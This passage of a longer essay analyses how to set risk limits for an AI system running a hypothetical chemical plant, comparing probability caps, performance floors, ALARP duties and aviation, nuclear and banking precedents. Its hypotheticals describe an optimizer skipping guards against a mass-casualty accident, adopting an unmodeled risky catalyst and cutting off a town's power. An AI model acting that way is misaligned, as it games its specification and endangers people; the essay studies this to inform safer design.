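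Safety engineers have two better reasons to prefer copies. One is that a single policy is easier to verify. If a developer tests 1,000 different policies 299 times each and sees no harm, it can certify with 95% confidence that each policy's probability of harm is at most 1%. If it runs all 299,000 trials on one policy and sees no harm, the certified limit falls to 0.001%, which is each plant's equal share of a 1% budget for the whole fleet. A formal proof also has to cover only one policy, and experts can examine that policy far more closely than they could examine a thousand.

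The other reason is that copies are easier to repair. If C starts with local faults, the fleet has its first accident after about five weeks on average. If engineers then need two weeks to find the gap and correct every copy, they should expect about 0.4 further accidents in that time, instead of ten a year indefinitely. With a thousand different policies, the lesson from one accident might not apply to the other 999. But if one event causes C everywhere, all thousand copies have the accident at once, and the repair comes too late to prevent any of them.

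An update sent to every copy at once can itself be a shared cause of failure, so operators should try it at a few plants first, even when the delay leaves the others exposed for another week.

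## Is it better to minimize the probability of harm and fix the performance required?

A designer can set a *performance floor*, a minimum level of performance that the optimizer must reach while making harm as unlikely as possible, instead of capping risk and letting the optimizer improve performance. For the plant, the floor could be a limit on how much the AI system spends on guards. The two arrangements lead to the same policies as long as nothing changes, so switching to a floor doesn't by itself stop the plant from leaving accident C unguarded. The policies differ when guards get cheaper or more expensive.

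### Two rules called "safety first"

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that investors minimize the probability that their final wealth W falls below a disaster level s. As *Risks and rewards minimizing shortfall probability* explains, Roy used Chebyshev's inequality, which needs only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of final wealth:

P(W ≤ s) ≤ σ² / (μ − s)²

The bound is lowest for the portfolio with the highest (μ − s)/σ, the number of standard deviations between expected wealth and disaster. Suppose disaster means ending with less than $80. If one portfolio has a mean of $110 and a standard deviation of $20, its mean is 1.5 standard deviations above that level. If another has a mean of $105 and a standard deviation of $10, its mean is 2.5 above it. Roy's investor picks the second portfolio. If wealth is normally distributed, the second has a 0.6% chance of disaster and the first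 has a 6.7% chance.

Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, reversed this. His investor maximizes expected wealth while keeping the probability of disaster within a stated limit. With a 10% limit, he picks the first portfolio because it complies and earns $5 more on average. According to *Utility concept applied to the theory of insurance*, classical insurance theory similarly assumed that a company should reinsure as little as possible, subject to a condition on its probability of ruin. The plant's AI system treats guards the same way. The name "safety first" can mean either rule, and *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (2000) uses it for Telser's.

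Roy's rule is still in use. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) applies it to people who draw a planned income from their savings. The planned withdrawals are the performance floor, and the investor chooses the portfolio most likely to fund all of them.

### Planning for the highest chance of success

Planning researchers have a version of Roy's rule called MAXPROB, which ignores costs and finds the policy most likely to reach a goal. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) uses it to find dead ends, the states from which no policy can reach the goal.

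Many policies may be equally likely to succeed, so planners often use cost to break the tie. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes two ways to do this. One counts costs only in runs that reach the goal, and the other also counts the costs of a failed run up to the point where success becomes impossible. In both, even a tiny gain in the probability of success outweighs any cost. In the plant, a planner using either method would buy all four guards for $18 million.

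A designer can bring performance back in by making it part of the goal. White's *Minimising a threshold probability in discounted Markov decision processes* (1993) looks for the policy most likely to earn a total discounted reward above a given level. Write F(s, x) for the lowest achievable probability that the total from state s is x or less. Then

F(s, x) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) F( s′, (x − r(s, a)) / γ )

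After each reward, the planner updates the target by subtracting that reward and dividing the result by γ, because later rewards count for less. The best action therefore depends on both the state and how much of the target remains.

*Revisiting Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, by Hou, Yeoh and Varakantham, studies the corresponding problem for costs, in which the planner maximizes the probability of staying within a budget. Suppose a driver can choose between a highway, which takes 20 minutes with 80% probability and 60 minutes otherwise, and side roads, which always take 35. With 40 minutes left, the side roads are certain to be fast enough. With 30 minutes left, only the highway can get the driver there on time, so the driver takes it and accepts a 20% chance of arriving half an hour late.

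Later work extended White's problem to tasks that end when the process reaches a target set. In *Equivalence classes for optimizing risk models in Markov decision processes*, Ohtsubo and Toyonaga (2004) showed that eight ways of maximizing or minimizing such probabilities fall into two classes.

### The same frontier from two directions

Let V(ε) be the best performance achievable with a risk of at most ε, and suppose that a looser cap on risk always allows better performance. If we instead require a performance of at least V(ε) and minimize risk, the best policy under the cap meets this requirement with a risk of at most ε. No policy can meet it with a lower risk ε′, because V(ε′) would then be at least as high as V(ε), which contradicts the assumption. So the lowest possible risk is ε, and the same policies solve both problems.

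Under the 0.7% cap, the plant's best mixture saves $7 million on average. If the designer instead requires those savings and tells the system to minimize the probability of an accident, the result is the same. Leaving C unguarded saves the most money per percentage point of added accident risk, so the system again does this with probability 0.7, and the expected death toll is again seven.

*Optimal Insurance to Minimize the Probability of Ruin* (2020) notes the same duality for someone buying insurance. If α is the lowest probability of ruin achievable with wealth w, then w is the lowest value-at-risk achievable at level α, and the same insurance contract achieves both.

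If the plant can't mix policies, the two rules lead to different choices, and any slack is in the quantity the designer has limited. Under the 0.7% cap, the plant leaves only B unguarded, at a risk of 0.5%. If it must save at least $7 million, the safest choice is to leave C unguarded, which saves $10 million at a risk of 1%.

Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, traces the whole frontier by solving Telser's problem for every possible cap. One of his examples has three portfolios on it:

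| Share in the riskier asset | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 0.89 |
| 67% | 55% | 0.97 |
| 100% | 75% | 1.12 |

An investor who tossed a coin to choose between the first and last portfolios would have the same 55% chance of ruin as with the middle one, but a higher expected wealth of about 1.0. The middle portfolio is therefore never the best for someone who trades ruin against wealth at a constant rate. Yet Telser's rule picks it if the chance of ruin is capped at 60%, and Roy's rule picks it if expected wealth must be at least 0.95.

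Arzac mainly objects to fixing the cap in advance, because then no increase in expected wealth, however large, can justify a slightly higher probability of ruin. This conflicts with the axioms of expected utility. A fixed floor has the same fault, since no improvement in safety can justify spending one dollar more than the floor allows. Arzac advises working out the whole frontier before choosing a point on it, which seems right for a regulator too, whichever quantity is fixed.

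### When guards get cheaper or more expensive

At the original prices, a 1% cap and an $8 million spending limit both leave only C unguarded. If the price of C's guard falls from $10 million to $2 million, all four guards together cost $10 million, and D's guard becomes the most expensive per percentage point of risk removed.

Under the 1% cap, the system buys C's guard, leaves D unguarded and spends $5 million. Under the spending limit, it has to save only $2 million, so it leaves D unguarded with probability 0.4.

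| Situation | 1% cap: spending | 1% cap: risk | $8 million limit: spending | $8 million limit: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | $8 million | 1% | $8 million | 1% |
| C's guard costs $2 million | $5 million | 1% | $8 million | 0.4% |
| Every guard costs twice as much | $16 million | 1% | $8 million | 1.8% |

Under a cap on the probability of harm, the plant uses the cheaper guard to save money, whereas under a performance floor it uses the guard to reduce risk. (Without mixing, the plant under the spending limit would leave B unguarded, and its risk would be 0.5%.) The path planners with a cap likewise used better error correction to take better routes rather than to fail less often.

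The difference in expected deaths between the two rules is smaller than one might expect from the difference in risk. Expected deaths fall from 10 to 0.05 under the cap and to 0.02 under the spending limit. Nearly all of this reduction occurs because C's guard becomes cheap enough to buy, which happens under both rules.

The last row of the table shows the case against a floor. If every guard doubles in price, the capped plant spends twice as much and its risk stays at 1%, while the plant with a fixed budget leaves C unguarded all the time and D unguarded 80% of the time. Similarly, if accident C becomes twice as likely, the capped plant must spend $13 million, while the risk at the plant with a fixed budget rises to 2%.

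A floor can also make an optimizer gamble if the optimizer is already below it. Suppose an investor has $90 and disaster means ending below $100. Keeping the money in cash makes disaster certain. A fair bet that wins $10 with 90% probability and loses everything otherwise cuts the probability of disaster to 10%, so Roy's rule recommends the bet. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) finds that Roy's rule can produce highly leveraged strategies of this kind if the investor drops a separate requirement on expected wealth.

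Arzac defends such gambles for people below a subsistence level, and cites research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors. The defence is weaker for a plant that is behind on its annual output, because people nearby would bear much of the loss.

### Using both limits

A designer can keep the cap and minimize risk below it. With C's guard at $2 million, the plant would then run at 0.4%. If every guard doubled in price, no policy could meet both the cap and the budget, since the cheapest way to stay at 1% would cost $16 million. The system would have to report this, and a person could decide whether to raise the budget, relax the cap or close the plant. With only one of the two limits, the optimizer would make that choice automatically.

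Filar, Krass and Ross (1995), in *Percentile performance criteria for limiting average Markov decision processes*, study when both limits can be met by asking whether any policy reaches a given long-run average reward with a given probability. But many policies may meet both limits. After the price of C's guard falls, the plant can comply at any risk from 0.4% to 1%, and if it still aims to save money, it will go back to 1%.

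So the designer also has to say what the optimizer should do with the remaining freedom. In *Optimizing Expectation with Guarantees in POMDPs*, Chatterjee, Novotny and colleagues criticise planners that maximize the probability of reaching a threshold and optimize nothing else. Their own method maximizes the expected payoff while guaranteeing a minimum payoff. For the plant, a duty to reduce risk below the cap would be another way to use that freedom.

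### Who sets the floor?

Someone has to decide how much performance to require, and the plant's owner has a reason to ask for more. After C's guard gets cheaper, the owner can see that a rival under a 1% cap spends only $5 million. If the owner raises the requirement by cutting the spending limit to $5 million as well, the plant leaves D unguarded all year, its risk returns to 1%, and the safety gain is lost.

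This matters less when the person who sets the floor also bears the risk, as when a retiree plans larger withdrawals and may run out of money. At the plant, the owner keeps the savings while the neighbours face the danger, so without a cap, a floor that the owner can change does little to protect the neighbours.

A high performance requirement can make it impossible to always guard against the worst accident. At the original prices, skipping the guards for A, B and D saves only $8 million, so a plant with an $8 million limit must sometimes skip C's guard too to save the required $10 million. Even an optimizer that minimizes expected deaths instead of the probability of an accident has to leave C unguarded a fifth of the time, which results in about 2.1 expected deaths a year. Raising the limit to $10 million would cut that to 0.065.

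Regulators would find a performance floor easier to audit than a cap on risk, because they can check spending or output within a year, whereas a plant's true risk may stay unclear for decades. But to confirm that a system has minimized risk, they also have to show that no other policy with the same performance is safer. That means comparing sixteen choices for the plant without mixing, but for a system with millions of possible policies, it is likely to be much harder than checking that one policy stays under a cap.

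### Harms outside the specification

Minimizing the specified risk doesn't protect against harms that the world model leaves out. The catalyst in the earlier example saves $3 million a year but has a 2% chance of causing a leak that no model includes. A plant with an $8 million limit would adopt it too, if the savings count towards the limit, because it could spend the money on guards. The modeled risk would fall from 1% to 0.7%, while the real risk would rise to about 2.7%.

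A budget of $18 million would remove this motive, since the plant could then afford every guard. But a real plant always has some remaining risk, so a system that minimizes risk always has a reason to reduce it further. It might cut off electricity to the nearby town to secure its own supply. Under a cap, the system would have no safety reason to do this once it had met the cap.

A critic of Dalrymple's proposal raised a version of this problem in a discussion with him, arguing that an AI system that acts conservatively enough to satisfy many possible safety specifications would probably be paralysed. It might do nothing, or keep the world locked into some least-harmful path. That path needn't be good, because the specifications describe what is safe and not what people want.

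Dalrymple agreed that doing nothing was the most likely way for the plan to fail. He thought that some ambitious tasks could avoid this failure, such as building robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or permanently altering existing structures. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, he also proposes specifying the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. Such tasks set a minimum level of performance that a system can't meet by doing nothing and gains nothing by exceeding.

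However, a performance floor doesn't rule out the least harmful path. Dalrymple replied to that worry that locking the world into one path removes far more uncertainty than a reasonable risk threshold requires, such as one catastrophe per thousand years. His reply depends on having a cap on risk, because a system that minimizes risk would keep reducing it after meeting the threshold.

He also suggested an objective that penalizes lock-in directly, based on how far the distribution of outcomes under the system diverges from the distribution that would occur without it in cases where the goal happens to be met. If the goal can be met in a thousand equally likely ways, a system that forces one of them has a divergence of ln 1000, or about 6.9, and a system that leaves them all equally likely has a divergence of zero.

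The critic replied that even a threshold of one catastrophe per thousand years might be met mostly in ways that people would hate. The penalty could also work against people's interests, because they want many things that no specification mentions. For example, if the town's river is polluted in half of the cases where the goal is met, the penalty discourages the system from keeping it clean.

As a further safeguard, Dalrymple proposed giving the system an objective that covers only a limited period. The critic asked whether this would also remove any guarantee about what happens afterwards. It could at the plant, because an objective that counts only this year's accidents gives the system no reason to repair a pipe that will burst next year.

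## Should a numerical limit be a ceiling with a duty to go lower?

Under British safety law, an operator whose risk is within the limit must still reduce it wherever that is reasonably practicable. Engineers call this duty *ALARP* ("as low as reasonably practicable"). In the plant example, it makes the AI system guard against accident C, which would kill a thousand people. The system still runs at a 1% risk, but leaves the much milder accident D unguarded instead.

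### From a coal mine to three regions of risk

The main court case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. The owner could omit a precaution only if there was a "gross disproportion" between the two, so a precaution is still compulsory when the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the risk.

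Guidance to inspectors from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), builds on this ruling. The greater the risk, the more an operator has to spend on reducing it, whether or not it can afford the precaution. In an earlier example, a firm worth $500 million left C unguarded because it could never have paid for a thousand deaths. Its wealth wouldn't affect the ALARP test, which depends on the deaths a guard averts, not on what the firm stands to lose.

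In 1986, the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set out what level of risk is tolerable for nuclear power stations, and HSE then did so. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the idea to other industries and divides risks into three regions.

| Region | Yearly risk of death for one person | What HSE expects |
|---|---|---|
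| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, with rare exceptions |
| Tolerable | Between those figures and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a reasonably practicable measure is available |

These figures are guidelines, and HSE doesn't apply them rigidly. It is now reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the principles behind the three regions (HSE, 2025).

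Under a separate criterion for disasters, HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. If unguarded, accident C has a yearly probability of 1 in 100, which is fifty times the limit, so this criterion alone would stop the plant from leaving C unguarded all year. But a plant that can mix policies could still skip the guard with probability 2%, which would mean 0.2 expected deaths a year.

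The duty to reduce risk is separate from these limits. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (October 2025), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors that a risk can be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) and still be unacceptable. A risk can also be broadly acceptable before the operator has shown that it is ALARP.

### ALARP as an optimization

We can approximate ALARP by adding a charge for the remaining risk to the plant's problem:

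minimize S(x) + κvD(x)  subject to  P(accident) ≤ ε

Here S is spending on guards, D is expected deaths, and v is the value of averting one death. The *disproportion factor* κ is the highest ratio of cost to benefit at which a guard is still compulsory. The operator doesn't actually pay the charge, which only determines the guards it has to buy. With v at $10 million, the plant's four guards compare as follows:

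| Guard | Cost | Expected deaths averted | Value of those deaths averted | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | 0.005 | $0.05 million | 20 |
| B | $2 million | 0.01 | $0.1 million | 20 |
| C | $10 million | 10 | $100 million | 0.1 |
| D | $5 million | 0.05 | $0.5 million | 10 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the duty requires only C's guard. That would leave a 2% chance of an accident, so the system must remove another percentage point to meet the 1% cap. It does this by guarding A and B for $3 million rather than D for $5 million. The plant spends $13 million, the probability of an accident stays at 1%, and expected deaths fall from 10 to 0.05 a year.

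A higher factor changes the harms but not necessarily the total risk. With a factor of 10, the system guards C and D and leaves A and B unguarded. The total risk is again exactly 1%, with 0.015 expected deaths. The system buys all four guards only if the factor is above 20.

So ALARP stops the optimizer from saving money on guards against the worst accident, which a cap on probability encourages. But it gives the optimizer no reason to leave slack once the remaining guards cost too much for the deaths they would prevent. Like the CVaR cap, it also relies on estimated death tolls. It doesn't cover dangers that nobody could reasonably foresee, which might include the leak from the plant's new catalyst.

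The formula is also weaker than HSE's own rule when two precautions overlap. Suppose a hazard is expected to cause 0.1 deaths. A $1 million valve would avert 0.09 of those deaths, and a $2.5 million containment system would avert them all. The containment system costs 2.5 times its benefit, which is below the factor of 3, so HSE's rule counts it as reasonably practicable. But the formula selects the valve, because its cost plus the charge on the remaining risk is $1.3 million, compared with $2.5 million for the containment system.

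HSE compares each option with the present situation, then expects the operator to adopt the one with the least remaining risk whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate. Here that is the containment. An optimizer could avoid the containment by installing the valve first. The containment would then avert only 0.01 further deaths, and its cost would be 25 times the value of averting them. Oil & Gas UK's *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), written for the offshore industry, recognises that one measure can make another no longer reasonably practicable in this way. A regulator therefore has to see the whole list of options before the operator buys any of them.

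### Reverse ALARP

Suppose the plant's existing guard against D breaks. Repairing it would cost $5 million, ten times the value of the deaths the repair would avert. The formula is the same for a broken guard as for one the plant never had, so with a factor of 3 it doesn't require the repair.

Oil & Gas UK call this argument *reverse ALARP* and reject it. For example, an operator might argue that repairing a safety system isn't worth the money because the oil platform will close soon. Oil & Gas UK reply that the system must have been good practice when the operator installed it, so the operator has to restore it unless the original reason for it has gone, for instance because the platform no longer handles the dangerous substance. The same objection applies to an operator that removes a working protection because the risk would still be tolerable without it.

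HSE lets operators relax their controls when circumstances change, as long as the risk remains ALARP. HSE expected this to be exceptional in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, its now-withdrawn guidance for major-hazard inspectors. One example it gave was new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than previously thought.

To apply the ban to an optimizer, a designer has to add another constraint that makes the system keep any guard it buys for as long as the hazard exists. But an optimizer that plans several years ahead will count the cost of never being able to drop a guard, and may put off buying one that isn't yet compulsory.

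HSE also expects most controls to be in place all the time. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the guard must be there however briefly anyone uses the machine. That would rule out the earlier schedule in which the plant hired C's guard for 110 days a year. ONR doesn't generally accept a temporary increase in risk just because it is short. It may accept that an upgrade isn't worthwhile at an old facility that will close soon, but only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. Otherwise an operator could avoid upgrades by announcing a closure and then postponing it.

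### Fixed targets in aviation and American nuclear power

Designers of large aircraft work to a fixed target of less than one in a billion per flight hour for the average probability of each catastrophic system failure. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on certification rule 25.1309 explains how regulators chose this figure. Earlier aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore limited the combined probability of such failures to one in ten million per flight hour. They assumed an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them.

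Less severe failures have looser targets, so a designer can't use the allowance for minor failures on a catastrophic one. The guidance also forbids designs in which a single fault could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. The equal division probably also leaves some of the permitted risk unused, as it did for the path planners. But the guidance imposes no general duty to go below the targets.

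The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted safety goals in 1986, including that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death from other causes. The goals are not legal limits, and since 1998 the commission has let operators propose changes that make a reactor slightly riskier. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, it will normally consider a change that raises the yearly chance of core damage by less than one in a million. It will consider increases of up to one in 100,000 if the reactor's total yearly chance of core damage remains below about one in 10,000.

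Operators must also preserve several layers of protection and track the combined effect of their changes. The American rules still treat low risk partly as room for later changes, so an optimizer would have a reason to make as many as the commission allowed. The British ban on reverse ALARP is meant to prevent much the same behaviour.

### Do regulated firms run up to their limits?

Risks in British workplaces are usually far below HSE's limits. HSE put the yearly risk of death in 1999–2000 at 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. HSE says the limits "rarely bite", partly because they were designed for the activities hardest to control.

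This is only weak evidence that firms leave permitted risk unused by choice. The limit applies to each worker, and a sector's average can hide a few workers at much higher risk. A limit of 1 in 1,000 may also be so loose that good practice and ordinary self-interest keep most firms well below it, in which case it would not constrain an optimizer either.

Banks provide a better test because they report a risk figure that others can compare with their actual losses. In *How Accurate Are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (2002), Berkowitz and O'Brien studied six large American banks from 1998 to 2000. Losses should have exceeded each bank's daily value-at-risk on 1% of days, but this happened less often because the reported figures were generally conservative. When losses exceeded the figure, they could be much larger than it, and those days tended to come close together.

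In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?*, Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) found even more caution at the six largest Canadian banks. Over 7,354 trading days, losses should have exceeded the reported figure about 74 times, but they did so only twice. This caution was expensive because banks that reported higher risk needed more capital.

These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that banks under-report risk when their equity is low. They can both be right, because a bank with plenty of capital gains little from reporting a lower risk figure, and regulators raise its capital requirement if losses exceed that figure too often. A firm's record in easier times may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave under pressure.

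Banks also tend to hold more capital than the rules require. *The Determinants of Bank Capital Structure* (Gropp and Heider, 2010) concluded that capital regulation was only of secondary importance in explaining how much capital large American and European banks held between 1991 and 2004. During the pandemic, regulators encouraged banks to use their capital buffers to keep lending. *Caution: Do Not Cross!* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2022) found that banks close to the buffer threshold cut lending compared with other banks, apparently to avoid crossing it.

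A simple model explains this sort of margin. Suppose a firm aims for a risk that is k standard deviations below the limit, but its actual risk varies around that target with standard deviation σ. Each percentage point of risk is worth λ to the firm, and exceeding the limit costs it a penalty F. If the variation is normally distributed, the best margin satisfies

φ(k) = λσ / F

where φ is the standard normal density. With λ at $5 million, F at $50 million and σ at 0.1 percentage points, k is about 2.7, so the firm stays 0.27 points below the limit. If better control reduces σ to 0.01 points, the margin shrinks to about 0.035 points. An AI system that can calculate its certified risk exactly has no such variation and needs no margin at all, even if the certificate itself is wrong.

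People have other reasons to stay below a limit. A manager may face prosecution after an accident, and engineers often follow a standard without working out how much risk they could add. Few firms have time to look for every permitted saving. An optimizer is built to search for these savings, and prosecution and reputation will affect its choices only if somebody includes them in its objective.

Safety can also be profitable. About half of American nuclear reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety didn't deteriorate after these sales and that some measures of safety improved. A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while a fault keeps it shut. This incentive protects people against faults that interrupt production, but much less against a rare disaster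 that gives no warning.

### Thresholds for AI

AI companies and regulators mostly set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the probability that it causes harm. Under the European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers who sign the safety chapter define levels of risk for their most advanced models and decide which are acceptable. They may develop or release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after including a safety margin for problems such as tests that miss a capability.

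This mainly permits the developer to go ahead once the risk is acceptable. The developer also chooses the criteria, much as the plant's owner could choose its performance floor. The margin is useful, but a developer that wants to release a model as cheaply as possible can treat the limit minus the margin as the new limit.

The EU's AI Act sets a stronger duty for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those firms use in hiring. Once those rules apply, providers will have to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. That is closer to ALARP, though the wording doesn't mention cost.

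The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also uses capability thresholds. Before OpenAI deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field, the model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards during development as well. Because the framework doesn't quantify "sufficiently", nobody can calculate how much of the permitted risk a model uses, but a developer can still stop adding safeguards as soon as its reviewers are satisfied.

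A regulator could add a duty to reduce risk further without first agreeing on a numerical limit. ONR reduces the ALARP test to two questions: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why shouldn't it? An AI developer could answer both in writing before each release. The answers would be hard to compare between companies, but they would at least show which safeguards each company had considered and rejected.

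### Is the duty too vague and too expensive?

HSE has no formula for the disproportion factor, and the courts haven't provided one. At the Sizewell B inquiry, a former head of HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and about 2 to 10 for risks to the public, depending on the level of risk. In the plant, D's guard costs ten times its benefit, so an operator and a regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it is compulsory.

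Uncertain probabilities make this worse. In its withdrawn guidance, HSE warned that estimates of how often an accident happens can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. If the estimate for D were wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the ratio for its guard could be anywhere from 1 to 100. The same error would leave C's ratio between 0.01 and 1, so the duty would require C's guard in every case. ALARP can therefore still clearly require cheap protection against a disaster, even though it is vague about borderline precautions.

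The more serious complaint is cost. Many people in the nuclear industry told the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), an independent review for the British government, that the way companies and regulators interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages excessive caution and delay. The taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended a national standard for tolerable risk, set by the government rather than by individual regulators. It also called for ministers to issue statutory directions on how to interpret ALARP, according to Out-Law News.

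Policy Exchange's *Fingleton Review Comment* (2025) reports that the prime minister accepted all the recommendations and promised legislation. A clear standard could prevent spending on trivial risks. But if operators no longer had to consider further precautions once they met it, the standard would become an ordinary cap, and an optimizer would have a reason to let risk rise to that limit.

When a company builds the same reactor design several times, ONR generally lets it use the previous plant as a template without reopening the earlier ALARP arguments, provided the risks are low and the company makes a suitable case. Assessing copies of an AI system this way could also save effort, but the copies would share any mistake in the first assessment.

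Formal verification is harder for ALARP than for a cap. As with a performance floor, the verifier also has to examine the alternatives. For each omitted precaution m, it has to prove that the cost would be grossly disproportionate:

cost(m) > κv × (expected deaths without m − expected deaths with m)

The verifier needs a lower bound on the cost and an upper bound on the deaths averted. It also has to check combinations of precautions, because two may work much better together than separately. Thirty possible precautions can be combined in more than a billion ways.

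ONR treats ALARP as mainly a matter of judgement and doesn't accept a cost-benefit calculation alone. It also expects operators to follow relevant good practice or achieve an equivalent standard. A verifier could check specific requirements like these even if it couldn't check the whole duty. If good practice required a guard against C, for example, the certificate would depend on that guard being in place, whatever the AI system estimated its costs and benefits to be.

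Independent engineers should write the list of possible precautions. A proof that covers every item on the list can still miss a cheap precaution that nobody included, and an optimizer that minimizes spending can spend less by leaving such precautions off.

Oil & Gas UK also require the gap between the estimated risk and the limit to be significantly larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. A plant with an estimated risk of exactly 1% under a 1% cap has no gap, so it fails this requirement. If the estimate could be wrong by 0.2 percentage points, the plant would have to aim well below 0.8%. The optimizer would probably still use all the risk that lower limit allows, but an error of the expected size would no longer put the plant over the cap.
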